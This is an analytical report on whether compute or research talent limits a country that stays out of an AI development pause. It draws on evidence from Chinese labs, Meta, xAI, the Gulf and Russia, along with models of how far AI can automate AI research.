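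While a holdout is catching up, the model it is trying to match stays the same size, so better methods let it run more full-size experiments on the same chips each year. Even if researchers can't replace full-size experiments at all, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the shortage of experiments would ease with time. The shortage would return once the holdout passed the frontier, because larger models need larger experiments.

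## What has experience shown about which input runs short first?

Chinese developers mostly say that chips run short before people, and DeepSeek's record partly supports them. But Meta has had far more chips than any Chinese start-up and still fell behind, so compute is not enough without a good team. A holdout with few researchers of its own, such as the United Arab Emirates, could run short of people first.

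### What Chinese developers say

At a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that "already very optimistic", according to the transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He thought the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He also said that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its own to serve customers. In the early days of Qwen, his team tried out ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it did not have the resources to run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

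Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who had come from OpenAI, thought the odds were quite high, since Chinese companies could quickly replicate any discovery and often improve on it. He named the machines that print circuits onto chips as one bottleneck, but suspected the core problem was a shortage of people willing to take big risks. He said Chinese researchers would happily work on pretraining because others had shown it could be done, but it was much harder to get them to explore continual learning (models that keep learning after training), where nobody knew what would work.

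Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that China's AI gap with the United States might be widening. He reasoned that American companies keep most of their models closed, and that the success of Chinese open models makes China look closer than it is. He thought younger researchers were more willing to take risks, and wanted the government to help free them from routine work for customers.

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes odds of less than 20% to researchers from several companies. In the transcript, only Lin gave a number.

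It is hard to tell whether researchers are cautious by habit or because they lack chips. A team that can run only one large experiment a month will naturally choose one that is likely to work, and might take more risks if it could run ten. But Yao, who had worked where compute was plentiful, still attributed some of the difference to culture and to OpenAI's earlier start. If he is right, chips matter most while China is catching up, and its researchers' willingness to take risks matters more once it is advancing alone.

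DeepSeek has complained about chips for longer than most. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its founder, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that bans on chip shipments were. In the same interview, with the Chinese technology site 36Kr, he also said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talent, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, *Liang Wenfeng*. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers blamed the model's narrower world knowledge on using less training compute, and planned to fix it with more pretraining. For its weaker performance on complex tasks, they also planned to improve the training recipe.

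In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its next model, V4, trailed the frontier by three to six months (Gordon 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). It also expected to struggle to serve enough users until Huawei shipped new chips in volume later in the year (TechRepublic, *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*).

Liang seems to have been gloomier in private. In July someone leaked what appeared to be minutes of his meeting with investors that spring. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him as attributing every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their compute. The company had the equivalent of some 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.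 He said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (those used for each token), roughly ten times as many as the best Chinese ones. He added that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that big even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg could not verify them (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Fan and Li also report that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because the leak had frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of the contents are genuine.

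In the minutes, which The Low Down published in translation as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang said that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He attributed DeepSeek's weakness in post-training mainly to a shortage of high-quality labelled data. He said this would take about a year to fix, and that more money or chips would not speed that up much. Data was therefore the tightest limit on post-training, and it also used up researchers' time, because half of the company's core researchers were labelling data themselves. Liang expected the shortage of AI talent to pass in two or three years, as it had for web engineers.

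In the most recent statement, from 6 December, MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said that limited compute had been the biggest constraint in building it. Chi and Xu (2026) reported this in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times that is otherwise about how well Chinese models run on Chinese chips. Yan also said that his team had made the model 55 times as efficient in two months by redesigning both it and the way it uses hardware.

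All these executives have reasons to blame chips. Doing so reflects well on their staff, whom rivals want to hire, and helps the executives ask for money or government support. Liang, for example, was speaking to investors. But blaming chips also contradicts Chinese officials who call American export controls futile.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that chips are scarce. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres to get American chips. The companies also act as though researchers are scarce. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made investors promise not to recruit its employees. According to Gordon, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had enough cash and wanted outside investment mainly to keep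 its researchers. This is better evidence of a shortage of researchers at DeepSeek than in China as a whole.

### Anthropic's case for compute, and the case for talent

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is the clearest outside statement that compute is the limit. Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but struggle to keep up because they lack compute. The paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that clever methods can't replace chips for long, because finding them takes experiments that also need chips.

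Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter export controls, which would achieve little if China were mainly short of people. Its conclusion matches what Chinese executives say, but they have their own reasons for saying it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Huawei figures also leave out other Chinese chipmakers, imports and rented chips.

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese laboratories lack both compute and capital (Chan 2026). Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. A holdout government could provide capital within months, but chips would take longer because China's factories can't yet make enough advanced ones and export controls keep them from buying the best equipment.

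In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang describe competition between models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent", because elite researchers drive the technology forward. *The Weakest Link*, by the American policy group ARI, suggests that a concentration of such researchers may explain why Western institutions have made the most important advances. Its examples are the Transformer, OpenAI's GPT and reasoning models, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players.

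This argument is strongest for discoveries that needed little compute, such as the Transformer. A company with 100 times as many chips but without the idea could have spent years improving older designs.

But Chinese models still trail American ones. If talent alone decided which models were best, and the NeurIPS count measured talent well, Chinese models should be at least level. So either the count misses the people who matter most, or the Americans' extra compute accounts for much of their lead. ARI also relied on 2022 figures for where elite researchers work, and the number in China has more than tripled since then.

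ARI holds that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, which could be compute, energy, data or talent. Anthropic similarly says that talent, data and better methods are irrelevant without enough compute. Both claims in effect assume an elasticity of substitution near 0, meaning that more of one input can barely make up for a shortage of another. If so, the scarcest input sets the limit, but the assumption doesn't show which input is scarcest.

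### DeepSeek, Meta and xAI

Comparing companies with very different amounts of talent and compute gives a rough test of which input runs short first. The table covers three models whose developers published enough to estimate training compute, which is roughly six operations per active parameter per training token.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
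| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Slightly better than Meta's Llama 2, which took less than a quarter of the compute |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Among the best open models of its time |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | As good as Llama 3.1 405B or better |

DeepSeek matched Meta's model with less than a tenth of the compute. It finished five months later, and if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, that delay would account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, leaving a factor of roughly four to seven. DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of other companies' models, and its compute figure leaves out its experiments. Meta also chose a design that uses every parameter for every token because it was simpler to train reliably, while DeepSeek's model used only about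 a twentieth of its parameters for each token. The choice of design was a research judgement, so its effect counts as talent.

DeepSeek has stayed close to the leaders since then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, reports that a small new model solved 74.2% of the tasks on a software engineering test, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are nearly equal, and DeepSeek chose which tests to publish. On general knowledge, which depends more on the size of the training run, the larger V4 trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A strong team seems able to make up for a shortage of chips on some skills better than on others. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, concluded that scarcity had driven DeepSeek to innovate but had also limited its progress.

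Meta had ample compute but was short of research talent. It expected to end 2024 with compute equal to nearly 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 30 times what DeepSeek reportedly had in 2026. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Chan notes that Alibaba's Qwen is now more popular than Llama among people who build on open models. The original Llama paper listed 14 authors, only three of whom still worked at Meta by May 2025. The company then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more.

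Meta's managers evidently thought they lacked the right people more than chips. However, much of Meta's compute served advertising and recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, so its AI researchers had far less than the total. The models' poor performance may also have caused some of the departures, rather than resulted from them.

Elon Musk and 11 colleagues founded xAI in 2023. The next year it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in about four months, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model led several tests. By February 2026 half of the 12 founders had left. xAI shows how quickly a new developer can catch up if it has enough chips and a small, experienced team. Several of the founders had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Google, so its example doesn't show that chips alone are enough. Keeping up may be harder. The comparisons that DeepSeek published in 2026 included closed models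 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no models from Meta or xAI.

The experience of all three companies is consistent with a laboratory needing some minimum of both talent and compute. DeepSeek had the researchers and gained most from more chips, while Meta had the chips and paid enormous sums for researchers. The size of that minimum can't be determined from these cases, because none of the companies changed one input while holding the other constant.

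### The Gulf and Russia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a better example than Meta of a developer with money and a small research base. Its Falcon 180B used slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3 but was only a little better than Llama 2. Timing could explain most of the gap between Falcon and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek had 15 more months of other people's discoveries to build on. At the same rates of progress as before, those discoveries would be worth a factor of 4 to 18 in compute. Llama 2 is a fairer comparison because it came out only two months before Falcon, and Falcon's extra compute brought little improvement over it.

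In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42, the UAE's main AI company, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This was a sensible way to save money, and the university has also trained models from scratch, but K2 Think shows how much a small research base can rely on work done elsewhere.

MacroPolo's 2022 sample of elite researchers included fewer than 35 people in the Middle East. Talent could therefore run short first for a Gulf state that stays out of the pause, at least once it passes the paused frontier and has no stronger model to build on. But the shortage might not last. A Gulf state can offer high pay and quick residence permits, and a pause could leave experienced people looking for work. If fewer than 150 people could build a frontier model, as David Luan suggested, a state would not need a large university system to assemble a team.

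The UAE's supply of chips might be less secure than its supply of research talent. In November 2025 the American government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, and American companies are due to use much of the new data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi. If the United States joined a pause and the UAE didn't, the American government could stop further shipments and tell American companies to withdraw. The UAE would keep the chips already in the country, but would struggle to add to or replace them.

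Russia could be short of both inputs. Sanctions have cut it off from legal purchases of advanced chips since 2022. Its most powerful publicly ranked supercomputer, which the technology company Yandex built in 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s. In raw speed they equal roughly 500 H100s, or a fortieth of what DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026. Russian companies have probably obtained more chips through other countries since then, but outsiders don't know how many. Russia has a strong tradition in mathematics and programming, but its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country.

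Giving Russia only chips or only researchers would probably achieve little, because Russia would soon run short of the other. Yandex started training one of its best models from Qwen, a Chinese model, as Abu Dhabi did with K2 Think. How fast Russia catches up may therefore depend largely on what Chinese companies release. If China joined a pause and its laboratories stopped publishing stronger models, Russia would lose its easiest way of catching up.

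### Could China pool its chips?

China could ease its chip shortage by giving more chips to one project. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models, which spread resources thinly, and that competition would reduce them to three or four.

Official figures suggest that China could pool a lot of computing power. Chi and Xu report that the country had 2,592 exaflops for AI at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, about a thousand times what an H100 performs at the precision usually used for such totals. China's stock would equal about 2.6 million H100s, and DeepSeek's share would be under 1%. A project with half the total would have 65 times as many chips as DeepSeek.

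In practice it would have much less, because the total includes old chips, idle ones and small data centres in remote provinces. A single training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. The largest run on Chinese chips that Chi and Xu mention, by the delivery company Meituan, used 50,000. China Telecom recently trained a model on 8,192 Huawei chips. Experiments are easier to spread out, since each data centre can run its own. Pooling would therefore increase the number of experiments sooner than the size of the largest model.

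The government could also leave existing chips where they are and direct new ones to the project. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 of its own, according to Chan. Huawei allocated DeepSeek only 16,000 chips, about 2% of Huawei's planned output, according to the leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Larger internet companies got more, and Liang said they needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could obtain some "noncompliant chips".

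Shifting chips from serving customers to research might help even more than merging. Suppose a company uses 80% of its compute to serve users and 20% for research. If the government ordered the company to halve its services, research would get 60%, three times as much. With equal weights on staff and compute and an elasticity of 1, research would go about 70% faster. The government would have to accept worse AI services and a loss of revenue that companies use to buy chips.

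A large enough pool of chips could also make people the scarcer input. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips come to about 56 for each of the 356 authors on its papers. If half of China's official total went to the two to four thousand people on frontier teams, each would have more than 300 chips. The real figure would be lower, for the reasons above, but even a fraction of that increase would let teams run experiments faster than their leaders could choose good ones. The shortage of people willing to take risks, which worried Yao, would then do the most harm.

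### Soviet uranium

The Soviet atomic project had strong scientists and stolen designs but was short of uranium. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that the uranium supply largely set the project's pace after 1945. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, had planned his first experimental reactor during the war but lacked the uranium to build it. In 1945 a Soviet team found over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year. The experimental reactor started up in December 1946 and the first plutonium production reactor in June 1948. The first bomb test followed in August 1949.

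Soviet physicists were ready to build a bomb before they had enough uranium, much as Chinese developers say they are ready for more chips. But the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States, and uranium was the bottleneck partly because spies had supplied a detailed description of a working bomb, which removed much of the scientific uncertainty. The Soviet government also ended its shortage within a few years by opening mines in Central Asia and taking ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. China has no comparable source of advanced chips, so its shortage could last longer.

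## Does AI that does research remove the talent limit?

AI systems can already do enough research to ease a shortage of human researchers, but as of late 2026 they don't remove it, because most models are still bad at predicting which ideas are worth testing. They also help a state with few chips less than they help the leader, because they need chips to run.

A model that can write the code for an experiment, run it and fix what breaks does work that a laboratory would otherwise have to hire someone to do. Running another copy of the model takes only more chips, so the limit on research becomes the supply of chips rather than people. A government that would need years to train a thousand more engineers could start a thousand more copies in an afternoon if it had enough spare chips.

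AI researchers add a fourth use for chips that already have to run experiments, train the next model and serve users. More AI researchers also mean more experiments waiting for chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *K*⁰·⁴⁵

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the compute available for research. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, which nobody has established.

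If two laboratories have equal human staff and one has nine times the compute, that one makes progress 2.7 times as fast (9⁰·⁴⁵). If AI does all the work, chips supply both the labour and the experiments. Each laboratory then does best by using 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% for experiments, and the one with nine times the chips makes progress nine times as fast. Duplicated work would reduce that advantage in practice, but a lead in compute would still speed up progress more than it does with human staff. This would matter less during a complete pause, because the holdout only has to reach a frontier that isn't moving, and any extra labour gets it there sooner.

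### How far automation has got

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from one company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

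The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. They saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

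*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, puts the part of the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That would remove the talent limit, at least for the company that had it. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and a pause could begin before any company built one.

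Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If better methods account for all of the acceleration, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Better methods in turn depend on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Given the uncertainty about the size of that speed-up, Cotra estimates that labour has increased four to nine times. The figure may now be closer to ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

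Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. By that conversion, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 implies that Anthropic's researchers work a little under four times as fast, which is at the bottom of Cotra's range.

A tenfold speed-up would be worth more than ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If Cotra is right, a holdout with several times as many researchers but weak AI could not match the pace of a laboratory like Anthropic.

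Tadepalli thinks AI caused less of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, which would also have sped up progress. Counting that compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In the formula, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. A holdout with Anthropic's AI tools but not its chips might therefore gain less than half of the acceleration.

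### Can AI choose what to work on?

Research is easiest to automate when a number shows whether an idea worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that most current efforts to automate it focus on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Many questions in AI safety have no such measure, so researchers often have to rely on judgement.

Most models do no better than chance at judging untested research ideas. Baig and colleagues gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Other researchers agreed with that preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Results for the rest, including the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

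Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Without the discussion and the confidence filter, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Research taste is hard to measure even in people, and the 77% applies to fairly clear cases.

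The test also has only 92 pairs, so a model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and *TASTE* can't rank the weaker models. A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning. And the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

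In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research methods from unsound ones. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and used the reviewers' scores as the correct answers. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Stricter instructions mostly made them reject good proposals instead.

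These results suggest that human research taste is becoming more valuable. If AI makes it ten times as easy to turn an idea into an experiment but the number of chips stays the same, a laboratory has to turn down far more experiments, and someone has to choose which to run. People whose main skill is carrying out other people's plans become less important. For China, that would reduce the value of thousands of competent researchers and increase the value of the few hundred who can lead a large training run.

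A holdout would need this judgement more after passing the paused frontier than while catching up, when the AI systems doing its research could try to match existing models' scores.

AI's taste may be improving faster than these tests suggest. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up, it typically implied that AI had matched the median researcher's taste by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the TASTE results, although proposals for safety research are an unusual test and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones tested.

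### Tasks that only people can do

People remain a bottleneck as long as research includes enough work that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a long list of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. The tasks complement each other, so doing one extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

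Let *a* be the share of tasks AI can do, *L* the number of human researchers and *X* the amount of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, but at 0.5, which is also within the usual range, the formula for total research labour is simpler:

*R* = 1 / [*a*² / *X* + (1 − *a*)² / *L*]

As AI labour grows without limit, the first term disappears and *R* approaches *L* / (1 − *a*)². AI can therefore multiply the work of the human staff by at most 4 if it can do half of the tasks, and by at most 100 if it can do 90% of them.

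The formula applies as long as AI labour is plentiful compared with the share of tasks it can do. If *a* is above *X* / (*L* + *X*), there isn't enough AI labour to do all those tasks, so people do some of them too and the total is *L* + *X*.

In the table, the holdout and the leader each have human staff worth 1. The holdout's chips run AI labour worth 1, and the leader's run AI labour worth 9.

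| Tasks AI can do | Holdout's research labour | Leader's research labour | Leader's advantage | Limit with endless AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.06 times | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 times | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 9 | 4.5 times | 25 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 5 times | 100 |

When AI can do only a fifth of the research work, having nine times the holdout's AI labour gives the leader almost no advantage, because human staff limit the pace on both sides. The same ratio gives the leader five times the holdout's total research labour when AI can do 90% of the work.

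The holdout gains nothing when the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50% to 90%, because it has too little AI labour to cover the extra tasks. Stealing a model that could do more kinds of work would therefore help it only if the model also did more work per chip. But better models usually do both, and the formula counts higher-quality work on the same task as more labour.

As AI automates research, people also stay valuable for longer in a country with few chips. At 90%, doubling the human staff raises the holdout's research labour by half, from 2 to 3, but the leader's by only a tenth, from 10 to 11.

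Tadepalli uses task length to estimate how quickly the human-only share is shrinking. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that only people could still do, so a human-only share of 50% would fall to 20% in just over four months. Software improvements account for a little under half of the growth in task length, so a holdout that matched the leader's software progress but had no additional training compute would need about nine and a half months for its share to fall that far.

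But the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it. Current models complete many software tasks that take people hours, yet most models could not reproduce the judgements that experts in TASTE made in about ten minutes per proposal. If choosing research directions is the last task to be automated, the share of research that only humans can do could shrink quickly at first and then stop shrinking.

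### Could progress run away in the holdout?

The model is mainly meant to find out whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. For that to happen, AI has to take over human-only tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI also has to fall fast enough, or a fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly over a growing number of tasks. In both cases, "fast enough" means that each round of progress makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

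Tadepalli measures each condition as a ratio that has to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs. A running-cost ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The running-cost ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

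Neither condition depends on how many chips or researchers a country has. In the model, a holdout with a ninth of the leader's compute could enter the same runaway acceleration, though it would start more slowly. That is too favourable to the holdout, because the model leaves out training compute and compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. But the model also assumes that some tasks always remain human-only, and it counts better-than-human research taste only as a gain in efficiency. A holdout whose AI became much better than people at choosing experiments could move faster than in the model.

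### How good would a holdout's AI researchers be?

At the start of a pause, China could automate research only with its best domestic models, the open-weight models anyone can download, and whatever foreign models it could rent or steal. Its domestic models trail the American ones by between two months and a year. When AI is improving quickly, even a short lag greatly reduces how much it helps with research. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. A Chinese laboratory six months behind in November would have had roughly the May level of help, and fewer chips to run the AI on.

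AI's help with research would improve as the holdout caught up, because each new model could help develop the next. AI would therefore probably speed up the last months of catching up more than the first.

A holdout that rented American models, openly or through fraudulent accounts, would avoid some of the chip shortage, because the models would run on American chips. If a pause moved compute to outside customers without tightening checks on them, the holdout could get AI researchers nearly as good as the participants' own, excluding the participants' unreleased models.

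Theft would be more serious if companies kept developing AI until they had a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. With the model, a holdout would no longer depend on its own staff's research taste, although it would still need chips to run copies and test their ideas. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a benefit in slowing down early, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil and worse methods to steal.

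### What a 9-to-1 lead in AI manpower is worth

Parrack argues that America's 9-to-1 lead in compute becomes a lead in AI manpower as models improve. If both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. The argument is sound for work that AI can do alone. For research, the table above shows that the lead helps little until AI can do most of the tasks, after which it helps a great deal.

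A pause would remove the part of the American compute lead that matters for research, and a cap could remove most of that part. Parrack's example has nine American units of compute and one Chinese unit, with half of the compute used for research. In that example, American companies could use the following amounts to make models more capable.

| Rule for American companies | Units for capability research | Compared with China's 0.5 |
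|---|---|---|
| No limit, with half of all compute going to research | 4.5 | 9 times |
| Larsen and Dean's cap of 15% | 1.35 | 2.7 times |
| Twice China's research compute, as Parrack suggests | 1 | 2 times |
| AI Futures Project's example of 5% | 0.45 | 0.9 times |
| Complete pause | 0 | None |

Parrack's option would take only 11% of American compute, so a cap can be strict and still preserve a lead in research. At 5%, the two countries would be about level. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. That would bring the American total to 0.9 units, though Chinese laboratories could read the research too.

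A limit on which models may do research, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum age of nine months, could put American companies behind even if they had far more chips. If Chinese models trail American ones by six months and China sets no such limit, its laboratories could use more capable models for research than American companies could. The American companies could run more copies of their older models, but extra copies would not help with tasks those models couldn't do.

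During a complete pause, the participants could still use their AI workers to strengthen computer security, run businesses and study safety. Whether they kept their 9-to-1 advantage in these areas would depend on how quickly the holdout's AI became cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software improvements cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a holdout with a ninth of the chips could run as many AI workers as the participants after about 23 months, if the participants' AI became no cheaper to run. It probably would, because the paused companies could still work on reducing that cost. The participants might therefore keep most of their lead in the number of AI workers while the holdout's AI learned to do work that theirs could not.

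The participants could also put their chips back into research if they saw the holdout pulling ahead. Suppose they restarted when the holdout was ahead by three months of progress at its own pace. By the formula at the start of this section, nine times the compute and equal staff would make them 2.7 times as fast, so they would catch up in just under two months. If the chips remained divided among competing companies, the largest company might have only 3.5 times as many as its Chinese rival and would need about four months. Both estimates assume that the two sides' AI systems are equally good at research. The holdout's would be better by then, so the longer the participants waited, the less their chips would help them catch up.
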